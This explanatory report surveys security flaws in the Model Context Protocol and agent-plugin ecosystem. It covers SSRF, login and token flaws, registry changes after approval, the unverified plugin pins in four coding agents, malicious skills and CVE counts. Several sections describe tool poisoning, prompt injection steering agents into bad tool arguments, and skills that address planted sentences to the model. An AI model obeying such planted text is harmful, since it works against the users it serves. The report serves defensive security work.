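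Weaviate, which makes a database for AI applications, now restricts the address settings in its module for connecting to Google's services to Google's own hosts. Where it is possible, this is probably the strongest kind of fix, because a short list of permitted destinations removes the need to list dangerous ones. The French state's digital directorate, DINUM, fixed its official server for the national open-data platform, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang also fixed its server.

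These five cases support Mohiuddin's prediction, but he found all of them himself while looking for this flaw. They show that very different teams can make the mistake, but they can't be used to estimate what share of servers have it. Other reports suggest that he wasn't just lucky in his choice of targets. In September the developers of Laravel, a framework for building websites, fixed an SSRF flaw in their AI development kit. Its server had fetched addresses attached to chat messages without validating them. Barnes (2026), in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*, noted that the flaw had no CVE yet, so some automated scanners might not report it.

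A critical flaw in mcp-fetch-server, an independent project for fetching web pages, followed on 2 December. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) places it in the two functions that validate addresses, so the developer had seen the danger but written a faulty check. Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw.

### Danger from the server to the client

A client can also be the victim, because it receives text from servers and passes some of it on to the computer. A serious example is mcp-remote, a program that lets hosts that support only local MCP servers use servers on the internet. It was popular in early 2025 because most hosts had that limitation.

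When a remote server requires the user to log in, mcp-remote asks the server for the address of the login page and opens that address in the user's browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) reported that a malicious server could reply with a specially written address that made the user's computer run commands. The developer had assumed that the reply would be the address of a web page, but the code accepted any well-formed address. On Windows, mcp-remote opened the address through a shell, which could run text in the address as a command. On macOS and Linux, it did not use a shell, and JFrog could start programs but had only limited control over them.

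The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity and affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. Glen Maddern, the main maintainer, fixed it promptly in version 0.1.16. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. That figure is better read as the number of people running the software than the number in immediate danger, because an attack also required them to connect to a malicious or hijacked server, or to use an unencrypted connection that someone on the local network could intercept.

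No language model took part in this, because the login happens before the model calls a tool. Even a model that fully resisted prompt injection would have made no difference. Users who connected to a new server probably thought they were only deciding whether to let the agent use the server's tools, but they were also trusting the server with their own computer.

The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes another login flaw, in MCP's official Python development kit. The flaw let a malicious server redirect the login exchange and steal the user's credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it.

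### Why a trusted user's agent still sends untrusted arguments

A programmer who types a Git command already has a shell and can read or delete any file in the account. Accepting every Git option from that person gives them no new access, and a small wrapper program that passes the options along only adds convenience. By that reasoning, the flaws in mcp-server-git seem minor, since the server ran on the user's machine, under their account, for their own agent.

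The model, rather than the user, writes the arguments in a tool call, and outside text may have influenced what it writes. The call contains the tool's name and arguments but no reliable record of where each argument came from. A path typed by the user reaches the server in the same form as one planted by an attacker, so the server has to check every path as if an attacker had supplied it.

Syed's draft describes two assumptions that often fail together. The host trusts the server to keep its tools within their proper limits, while the server trusts the host to send vetted arguments. Each side can then skip the check because the other is supposed to have made it. The draft recommends that servers must treat every argument as untrusted, and Techzine gives the same advice in its report on the Git flaws.

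Baruch Weizman, Cyata's chief technology officer, told SiliconANGLE that traditional assumptions about trust boundaries "collapse" once a model takes part in the decisions. That is true of the assumption that a trusted user means trusted input. Traditional input checks have remained more reliable, and the repairs to mcp-server-git would have been familiar to a web developer twenty years ago. These checks also help when nobody is attacking, since a model can get a path wrong by itself.

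Such a check can't show whether the user wanted the call. With all three Git flaws fixed, a planted instruction might still lead the agent to change the wrong file in the right repository using only valid arguments. The Git server also couldn't detect that the agent was able to write files through a different tool, so Cyata advises users to review which servers they run together.

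## How do agents and tool servers fail to check who is asking?

The repaired Git server rejects bad arguments no matter who sends them, but whether the sender should be able to call the server at all is a separate question. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. An issue tracker authenticates a programmer by accepting a login, then authorises a request by checking that the programmer may read that project's issues.

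### Where each check belongs

For a local server, the operating system does much of the checking. The host starts the server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it directly, so the server has no network address that a stranger could contact. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July version of the standard, tells such servers to take any credentials they need from their environment, meaning the settings they receive at start-up.

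A remote server is open to anyone who can reach its address. MCP's rules for these servers use OAuth, a standard that lets people give one program access to their account at another service without sharing a password. Besides the client and the MCP server, it needs an authorisation server, which logs the user in and issues access tokens. A login goes roughly like this:

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points to a document that names its authorisation server.
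2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens the login page in the user's browser. Its request names the MCP server it wants to use and a return address for the result.
3. The user logs in and approves the access, and the browser takes a short-lived code to the return address.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every call. Each time, the MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server.

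A token can also carry scopes, such as permission to read files but not change them. If a call needs a scope the token lacks, the server should refuse and name the missing scope so the client can ask the user for it. But scopes are coarse. A scope for reading issues doesn't determine whether the user may read a particular issue, and only the server's own code can check that.

Some servers correctly verify who the caller is but don't check what that caller is allowed to do. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Grackle-Ai/Mcp package* describes a server in which some tools skipped a permission check that similar tools performed. The server used a single key with full access to call the system behind it, and that system didn't check callers either. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues,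 who found that servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation regardless of who makes the next call.

### Servers that ask for no credentials

Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55 per cent of 7,973 live MCP servers offered their tools without any authentication. Another 29 per cent relied on a static token or key, which works like a shared password, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth. They located servers through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and counted those that replied correctly.

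Most of the open servers the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

An attacker doesn't need prompt injection to exploit a server that requires no login. The attacks on the Git server depended on getting a model to write a bad argument, but without a login check the attacker can send the argument directly, as often as necessary. This makes every other flaw in the server easier to exploit.

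Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, also tested for those other flaws. Four scans in July 2026 found 640 live servers, and Padilla's software tested 414 of them. It recorded an authentication weakness in 380, or 91.8 per cent, but it counted every server without OAuth as weak, including some that used static tokens or keys. Only the 21 July scan counted servers whose tools required no credentials, and it found 106 among 464. The audit also left out servers that rejected its opening messages, as a well-protected server might, so 91.8 per cent is probably too high for internet-facing servers in general.

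Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 unauthenticated tools whose names and descriptions suggested that they ran commands. After manual checks, 68 vulnerabilities were worth reporting. At the time of the paper, 19 were public and 49 were under a 90-day embargo, with a batch due for release in October 2026. The published cases include familiar flaws. One server inserted a search term directly into a database query, and its maintainer has released a patch. Another fetched any web address a caller supplied, until it was limited to a list of approved sites.

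Two other counts give very different rates of missing authentication. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of registry entries, looked for servers that disabled authentication, listened on every network connection or accepted requests from any website. Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)*, used data from the AllMCPs directory. This is the newest count but the weakest evidence, because it comes from a personal blog.

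| Source | Population | Share without authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 41% |
| Padilla, scan of 21 July | 464 live remote servers | 23% |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | 14,353 registry entries | About 7%, including other open network settings |
| Aleinikov | 8,774 remote servers | 53% |

The census figure is low partly because many of its entries have no remote version and may not need a login. It also includes a correction for false alarms, since only 71 per cent of the findings in this class were real. The four populations are too different to show a trend. Even one population can change quickly. Three days after Padilla's scan, 193 of its 464 servers had disappeared. Some were probably test deployments or laptops that had gone offline, which makes it hard to warn their owners.

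A program with a login page may still fail to authenticate its users. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that Langflow, a program for building agents, had an automatic login that gave any visitor an administrator's session by default.

### Requests from the same machine

Developers often don't require a login for a program that accepts connections only from its own machine, because they assume only the user can reach it. But the user's browser runs code from every site the user visits, and that code can send requests to local programs. These requests come from the same machine as the user's own, so the restriction on connections doesn't block them.

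MCP Inspector is Anthropic's official tool for testing MCP servers. It has a client and a local proxy, a go-between program that can start the server under test. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that the proxy didn't authenticate requests. Because the proxy could start programs, an outsider whose request reached it could run commands on the developer's machine. Anthropic received a first report of the flaw on 26 March 2025 and an independent one from Oligo Security on 18 April. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function and gives it a severity of 9.4. Version 0.14.1 added authentication.

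Browsers offer some protection through the same-origin policy, which normally stops code from one website from reading replies from another. A server can relax this policy through CORS settings, and a developer who allows every site removes the protection. DNS rebinding can also defeat the policy, just as it can defeat a server's check on web addresses. The attacker switches their host name to point to the user's own machine. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the local program as part of the attacker's site.

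The local program can detect this because the request still carries the attacker's host name. It should refuse any request whose headers contain an unexpected host or website. It can also create a random secret at start-up and require it with every request. This check is stronger because it also stops other programs on the machine that don't have the secret.

OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* warns developers that loose CORS settings and DNS rebinding can turn their machines into a gateway for remote commands. One program it covers, kubectl-mcp-server, connects agents to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. OX Security contacted the maintainers on 9 November 2025 and heard on 28 January 2026 that they had patched the flaw.

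A server may fail to check who is asking because of code its developer didn't write. In *One Click to Compromise*, skoveit (2026) traced missing authentication and loose cross-origin rules in two products to mcp-go, a library they shared. The problem also arises outside web requests, since an agent that takes orders through chat apps, as OpenClaw does, has to check who sent each message.

### Tokens that reach the wrong service

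Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers call other services on the user's behalf. A server for Notion, an online workspace, needs permission to call Notion. The easy shortcut is token passthrough, in which the server accepts whatever token the client sends and forwards it to the other service. The protocol's rules explicitly banned this by November 2025, and the July 2026 rules keep the ban.

With token passthrough, the MCP server can't check whether the user meant to give it access. It would accept a token the user granted to another application, so anyone who obtained one could use it through the server. Notion would also have trouble distinguishing the server's calls from those of the application that originally received the token, which would make its logs and limits less useful.

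The client should get one token for the MCP server, and the MCP server should separately get another from Notion with the user's consent. Each token should state its audience, the service that may accept it, and the audience must be specific enough to distinguish one service from another. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* records that separate deployments of the MCP Registry shared one audience, so a token meant for one deployment could work at another.

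Using two tokens also creates a risk, which Shen and colleagues class as a confused deputy. An MCP server may use a single identity at the outside service for all its clients. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may remember the approval. If a stranger's client then starts a login through the same MCP server, the outside service may skip the consent page and approve the request. To prevent this, the MCP server must get the user's consent for each client before it forwards the login.

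Zhou and colleagues examined such logins in detail on 119 OAuth servers, of which 81 had a second login to an outside service. Every server had at least one flaw, and the researchers confirmed 325 in total. Three were especially common:

- 114 servers let an anonymous client register any return address. That address decides who receives the login code.
- 81 didn't properly enforce PKCE, a safeguard in which the client creates a one-time secret at the start of the login and must present it to redeem the code. Without it, someone who intercepts the code can use it.
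- 72 didn't show the return address on the consent page, so the user had no way to notice a suspicious one.

The sample was far from random because the researchers' method only worked on servers that let clients register automatically, which 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test. The most common flaw is in automatic registration itself, so the results are weak evidence about servers that don't offer it. An attacker would also usually need to persuade a user to open a link and approve a login, though the third flaw makes that easier.

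Most access tokens work for whoever holds them, so even a server that checks every token correctly can't recognise a stolen one. Mittwald, a German web host, let customers' AI assistants manage their accounts through an MCP server. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 of their projects. Clients can also leak credentials. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* reports that affected versions of MCP's official Python kit followed redirects to any host and could send an API key there.

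### How MCP's authorisation rules developed

MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on one machine, and its first version had no authorisation framework. Dhamsania (2026) compares the five versions in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*.

| Version | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; left to developers |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
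| June 2025 | Tokens tied to a named MCP server |
| November 2025 | A new way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Checks on which authorisation server replied; automatic registration deprecated |

The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gave an example in which the MCP server was also its own authorisation server, although the two could be separate. The June version narrowed the MCP server's job to checking tokens. It also required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain tokens meant for other servers.

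MCP servers now specify which authorisation server clients should use. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* argues that this creates a new danger for clients, because a malicious server can supply harmful login details. In the mcp-remote flaw, for example, such a server could use a login address to run commands on the user's computer.

The November 2025 version addressed the registration problem. A client can now identify itself with a web address, which leads to a document listing the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorisation server must reject any return address that isn't on the list. This is a better basis for trust than an anonymous registration. But the authorisation server now has to fetch an address that a stranger supplied, and the standard warns that this can allow server-side request forgery.

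When a client uses many authorisation servers, a malicious server could trick the client into sending it a login code issued by an honest server. To prevent this, the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol requires the client to record which authorisation server it chose and compare that with the issuer named in the reply. In its post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) described this check as a low-overhead mitigation for an attack that is more common when one client connects to many servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that a client must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another.

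### What the July 2026 version leaves to developers

Authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol, so a server that lets in every caller can comply with the standard. In the March 2025 version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) says only that web-based servers "should" follow the rules if they support authorisation, and the July 2026 version keeps the same wording. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory for these servers from March 2025, but the text does not require it.

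The new issuer check also has a gap. Authorisation servers "should" name themselves in their replies, but the client may accept a reply without a name if the server hasn't advertised that it will send one. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version. It would have been hard to require it immediately without breaking logins at servers that don't yet send it.

The standard doesn't cover how the authorisation server works internally, and each MCP server defines its own permissions, called scopes. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a call needs, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use. If a developer puts every scope on it, clients will ask users for far more access than necessary.

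### Why older servers lag behind

MCP went from no authorisation rules to a fairly complete framework in about a year, and Zhou and colleagues think many developers implemented only enough to make connections work. Padilla puts more of the blame on the development kits, which don't turn authentication on by default for network servers, so the easiest way to publish a server leaves it open. Padilla proposes having authentication on unless a developer deliberately switches it off.

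Backward compatibility also reduces the pressure to update. Model Context Protocol's policy now requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, and automatic registration still works. This is reasonable for users who depend on old servers, but it means a server's owner can skip the update and notice no difference. Clients need time to update as well. On the day of the July release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said support was still being rolled out across its products.

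Some evidence suggests that older servers are less secure. In the registry census, 44.2 per cent of servers that declared a connection method deprecated since March 2025 had a high-severity finding of some kind, against 12.3 per cent of those using its replacement. The first group had only 308 servers, and the old connection method is probably a sign of neglected code rather than the cause of the flaws.

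Neglected servers can also keep gaining users. In *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, Zorz (2026) reports that coding agents install deprecated servers that appear in their training data, including some with high-severity flaws that nobody is fixing.

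## What happens when a plugin changes after it was approved?

A programmer who installs a plugin approves what it contains that day. If its author later releases a new version, many agents will still treat the plugin as approved. Updates are usually welcome because they carry security fixes that neglected servers never get. But they can also add code that nobody on the user's side has read, possibly written by someone other than the person the user trusted.

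### How a plugin gets from its author to an agent

The author of a local file server typically keeps the code in a public Git repository and publishes a package made from it. The author then adds the server to a registry, a public catalogue from which agents install plugins. The official MCP registry lets anyone publish a server under a name. It stores an entry containing the server's description and location, rather than its code. The location may be a package on an older software registry or, for a remote server, a web address. Plugin marketplaces for programming agents work similarly. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes a marketplace as a catalogue file whose entries give the location of each plugin, often a Git repository. When a programmer installs a plugin, the agent downloads whatever is at the location in its entry.

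Everyone along this route could inspect the plugin, but some do so more thoroughly than others. The author may have colleagues who review each change, or may work alone. *Same Name, Different Server*, the registry census from September 2026, notes that the MCP registry largely lacks the signatures, proof of origin and automated malware review that older package registries built up over a decade. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, reports that skill registries mainly list what they find by crawling public repositories. A skill can therefore be listed without anyone deciding to include it. Some registries scan for malware, and some companies review a plugin themselves and approve a single version. Otherwise the review is left to the user, who may see little more than a name and a description.

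Installing a plugin gives it broad access in one step. Red Hat's (2026) advice on securing Claude Code plugins warns that every part of a plugin runs with all the user's permissions and without a sandbox, which would limit what it can reach. A skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user approves the installation but is never asked about those steps.

One approval lasts so long mainly because the agent attaches it to the plugin's name, which stays the same when the code changes. The new version therefore inherits the approval without anyone deciding that it should. Asking again at every update would be safer in principle, but a programmer with a dozen plugins would probably soon accept the requests without reading them.

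### How often do servers change?

Obada Kraishan, who carried out the census, downloaded the registry's full version history in August 2026. It went back eleven months and held 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers, 8,900 of which had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version with the next on the three things the registry records: the server's description, its packages and its remote addresses.

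Of the servers, 51.1 per cent had changed at least one of these. In 40.6 per cent, at least one change was silent, in that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. And 4.2 per cent had moved a remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
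| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

The figure for silent changes sounds more alarming than it is, because the census counts every rewritten description as silent, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake. Only about 4 per cent of the servers had silent changes but no rewritten description.

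The moves to another host matter more. Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a plugin that becomes malicious after users have come to trust it, and such a move is the closest thing to one that registry data can reveal. The plugin's name still works, but requests and any data they carry now go to a different machine, and MCP doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the 370 moves was malicious, and most were surely routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

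The 4.2 per cent figure barely depends on the most active publishers. One server had published 1,159 versions, but when Kraishan counted at most 20 version changes per server, the estimate moved by less than 0.05 percentage points. If anything, the figure understates how often remote servers change address, because many of the 8,900 servers have no remote address.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was 0 days. Kraishan infers that a typical user's review was out of date on the day of installation. That seems too strong, since people may install a server months after it first appears, and developers are quite likely to correct a new entry the day they publish it.

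### Why the registry can't show a changed tool

A registry entry briefly describes the server as a whole. The tool definitions that reach the model come from the server itself. The registry's format has no field for tool definitions, and none of the 72,606 version records contains one.

A developer can therefore change what the model reads about a tool without changing the registry entry. If the server comes as a package, the developer has to publish a new package to do this, but the operator of a remote server can change the tools at any time without publishing anything. Such a change could introduce tool poisoning into a tool that was harmless when the user installed it.

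Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from the servers' source code but compared versions using only the registry's own fields. The census therefore doesn't show how often tools change, and its drift figures are best read as a minimum.

*Same Name, Different Server* recommends that the registry keep a version history of tool definitions and publish the differences in a form that clients can read. A move to a new host would count as a breaking change and require the user's consent again. Until the registry does this, clients can use trust on first use. The client records the server's host and the package's digest, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and warns the user if either later changes. A client could fingerprint the list of tools in the same way.

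This method assumes that the first version was honest. It also can't detect new code running behind the same remote address if the list of tools stays the same.

### Does a changing server have worse security?

Kraishan also had source-code scan results for 6,699 of the servers with several versions. Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95 per cent confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 10 per cent of the servers without silent changes had such a finding (odds of 1 to 9), about 25 per cent of those with silent changes would have one, which is about 2.5 times the share.

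Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, and rewriting a description can't remove a login check from the code, so the link doesn't show that the changes make servers insecure. Kraishan suggests that silent changes and poor security are both signs of a loosely run project. Age and size could also explain part of the link, because the comparison that produced the 2.96 didn't adjust for either. In a separate analysis, the census reported more high-severity findings in older servers and in those with more code, and older servers have also had more time to change their entries.

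The link is a poor basis for judging any particular server, but it could be useful to a registry's staff, who can see these changes without reading source code and could start by inspecting the servers that change most.

### Pinning, and the check that four agents left out

A marketplace can pin a plugin to its reviewed version much more reliably with a Git commit hash than with a version number, because an author may be able to put different code under the same number. A commit is a saved snapshot of a project, and its hash is a 40-character identifier that Git computes from the project's contents and history, so altered code gets a different hash. A reviewer reads the code at one commit, and the marketplace records that commit's hash in its catalogue. Every agent should then install exactly that code, even if the author later changes the repository.

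Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that plugin updates had no version pinning, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got the newest version. That describes marketplace entries without a pin, but a marketplace can add one, according to Digital Matters. The drawback is that pinning also holds back security fixes until somebody reviews the new version and moves the pin.

On 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in how four programming agents handled pins. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could get different code installed while the pin still appeared to hold.

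Only the reviewed code was supposed to be installed, but the agents checked what they had requested instead of what they received. A file server makes much the same mistake if it checks the text of a path but not the location it leads to. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the missing check as a single line that looks up which commit is actually in the folder after the download and stops the installation unless it matches the pin.

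AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the replaced code was installed and run without any action from the user. The attacker did need to control the repository of a plugin the victim already used, whether as its author, through a stolen account or because the project had changed hands. That is a real obstacle, but pins exist to protect users in that situation. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and mentions in the post that its customers were unaffected, so its claim that the flaw exposed "millions of agents" deserves some caution. There is better evidence that the check was missing, since OpenAI's public list of changes includes one that verifies the commit.

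A marketplace can't fully fix this kind of flaw because the agent interprets the pin on the user's machine, so each vendor has to fix its own agent. AIR reported the flaw to all four vendors in June, and Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September.

| Agent | State of the fix on 27 September 2026 | What the vendor's public pages showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 (June) | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
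| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | An entry in the list of changes |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Nothing found |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June |

Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. Digital Matters found no CVE and no security advisory from any of the four vendors, so a company that relies on a vulnerability scanner might have had no warning. Claude Code's release notes listed nine changes, none of them about pins. For all four agents, Digital Matters advises users to control who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins refer to.

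### Skills that are malicious from the start

Pinning a plugin keeps the version the reviewer approved, even if the reviewer didn't notice that it was malicious. Skills are particularly hard to review because the harmful part may be a sentence addressed to the model.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* collected 98,380 skills from 11,246 repositories, flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630 of all the skills collected. It counted only deliberate abuse, not carelessness. The true number is probably higher, since malicious skills that weren't flagged at the first stage would have been missed. The collection was a snapshot, so it can't show how many of the 157 were harmless when people first installed them.

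ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, has had a much worse problem. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of more than 800 malicious skills, roughly a fifth of the registry at the time. Other counts are lower. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills, confirmed 76 by hand in an old copy of ClawHub, but the researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. They also counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name or author.

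Numbers like these are weak evidence of how many attackers there are. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86.3 per cent) used the same trick. The skill offers to do something useful but first requires the user or the agent to install another program, which contains the malware. The study attributes the repetition to a few large campaigns. Because the malware is in a separate program, a reviewer could read every file in such a skill without seeing it, and pinning the skill would have no effect on that program.

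*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that used a single line of configuration to send the agent's finance queries through an attacker's server. These queries could include stock symbols, portfolio identifiers and session tokens. Because it takes only one line of configuration, this pattern is one of the hardest to find by analysing code. Pinning the skill would have kept that line unchanged, but the attacker could still have changed what the server did with the queries.

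Registries that screen skills still miss some malicious ones. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of seven registries in which the software flagged 620 skills and a manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, with some in every registry. Three of the registries claimed to have security mechanisms, and the researchers found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills there. It's hard to say how well those registries' screening works without knowing how many skills they had already blocked, but a listing in a screened registry doesn't establish that a skill is safe.

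### What does Agent Plugins 1.0 require?

A new standard for packaging plugins came out on 6 August 2026, six weeks before AIR's disclosure. Its steering committee had members from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) announced in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* that Google was joining. The standard lets developers put skills and MCP server settings into one package that works with several agents. Previously, developers had to maintain separate packaging for each agent, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026).

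Agent Plugins 1.0 has fairly strict rules about what happens inside a package. A client must check where each path in the package leads and reject any that leads outside the plugin's folder. The command that starts a local server must name a single program and keep its arguments separate, so a plugin can't supply a line of text for the shell to interpret. Remote servers must use encrypted connections unless they run on the user's own machine. These rules address mistakes that have caused path traversal and command injection in tool servers. As the standard states, they don't confine the plugin once it is running.

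The standard has no requirements for integrity, meaning assurance that the installed code is the code somebody approved. It doesn't require a hash, a signature or proof of origin. A plugin's manifest, the file that describes it, needs to include only the plugin's name and the version of the standard it follows. The plugin's own version number is optional. Agent Plugins' *Client conformance checklist* has no integrity check either, so an agent could meet every requirement and still install something other than the reviewed code.

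The committee deliberately left this out of the standard. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, explains that each client remains responsible for installation, updates, publisher identity and signatures. There is a sensible case for keeping the standard small, because agents already distribute plugins in different ways and a short list of requirements is easier to adopt. Apache Magpie, a project with its own collection of skills, needed to add only one file to adopt the standard.

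But Plugin4Shell is a good argument against leaving integrity checks entirely to clients, since four vendors were each responsible for the same check and all four omitted it. Two of the affected agents, Codex and GitHub Copilot, are on the committee's list of compatible clients. The standard could have required clients to compare installed code with any pin they were given, without prescribing how marketplaces should work.

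The standard also makes it harder to recover from a bad update, because it requires clients to give each plugin that runs a local server a data folder and to keep the contents when the plugin is updated. Suggested uses for the folder include storing installed dependencies and generated code. If a malicious version has left code there, going back to the reviewed version won't remove it, so the user will have to clear the folder too.

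## Which kinds of flaw do the published counts show, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Counts of malicious skills varied with who did the counting, and counts of flaws in non-malicious software vary even more. Remote MCP's *The "S" in Tool Calling stands for Security*, a blog post, mentions headlines reporting that over 43 per cent of MCP servers had command injection flaws. *Same Name, Different Server*, the registry census, puts the share at about 0.18 per cent. Some researchers count public records, while others count suspicious lines of code or attacks they reproduced, and each method finds some kinds of flaw more readily than others.

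### Published CVEs for MCP software

He and colleagues searched CVE records disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026 for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol". They found 119 records, or 108 after removing duplicates and any that were only reserved or had been rejected. "MCP" also has meanings in chip packaging, industrial control and healthcare, and 72 of the 108 records were unrelated to the protocol. The researchers then dropped 8 that mentioned it only in passing and 4 that were incomplete or unconfirmed, leaving 24.

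Command injection accounts for 7 of the 24 flaws, path traversal for 5 and other ways of running code for 4. The researchers blamed poor input validation in 18 cases, weak access control in 4 and gaps in the protocol in 3. A flaw could have more than one cause. They rated 14 Critical and 7 High, which together make up 87.5 per cent of the total.

One of the 24 is there by mistake. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025) describes a copying error that swapped two functions in a Linux audio driver called nvhdmi-mcp. He et al. audited their filtering but sampled only records they had excluded, so the audit couldn't catch one they had wrongly kept. The dataset also leaves out the critical flaws in mcp-remote and MCP Inspector, although the paper refers to both.

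These errors hardly affect the main finding. If the audio driver were removed and the two missing flaws added, poor validation would account for 19 of 25 cases, or 76 per cent instead of 75. The severity figure is less reliable, because it counts the three flaws in Anthropic's Git server as Critical. Under version 4 of CVSS all three are Medium, and using those scores would cut the number of Critical and High flaws from 21 to 18.

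Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro report a larger count in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*. They filtered 330,239 CVEs of all kinds by keyword, had a language model check the matches, and found 102 CVEs for MCP servers up to the end of 2025, 95 of them from that year. He et al. have only 17 CVEs with 2025 numbers, including the audio driver. They simply searched for the protocol's name, so most of the gap probably comes from what each team accepted as an MCP flaw.

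Girnus and colleagues rate only 38.2 per cent of their MCP flaws as High or Critical. Missing scores may explain part of the difference from 87.5 per cent. Nearly half of the AI-related CVEs in their data have no severity score, and they seem to have counted these as not severe when calculating each category's share. That would explain why all eight of their categories fall below 48.9 per cent, the High or Critical share among scored flaws of all kinds. The 38.2 per cent is therefore best read as a minimum.

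Both teams find that command or code injection is the most common type of flaw. Girnus and colleagues attribute over 60 per cent of MCP flaws to some form of it, although only 664 of their 6,086 AI-related CVEs have a recorded weakness type.

### What a census of source code adds

A CVE records a flaw that somebody found and reported, so a list of CVEs can't show how common a flaw is among servers nobody has examined. For the census, Kraishan ran a scanner with 31 patterns over the source code of 14,353 servers. It flagged something in 2,183 of them (15.2 per cent) and something of high severity in 1,599 (11.1 per cent). Unauthenticated exposure was by far the most common class, at 9.57 per cent.

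The scanner often flags harmless code, so Kraishan read 42 findings from each of seven classes and judged what fraction were real. Multiplying this fraction, the scanner's precision for that class, by the share of servers flagged gives a corrected estimate of how common the flaw is.

For command injection, the scanner flagged 152 servers, or 1.06 per cent, but only 7 of the 42 findings that Kraishan read were real, a precision of 0.17. The corrected estimate is 1.06% × 0.17 ≈ 0.18%, or about 25 servers. Precision is low because pattern matching can detect a call to the shell but not whether a value from outside reaches it. Precision was higher for unpinned dependencies, meaning outside code that a server uses without fixing its version, where 39 of 42 findings were real, because the flaw is visible in a single line.

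| Class | Servers flagged | Share flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | 1,373 | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 425 | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch (SSRF) | 191 | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Ambient authority | 127 | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
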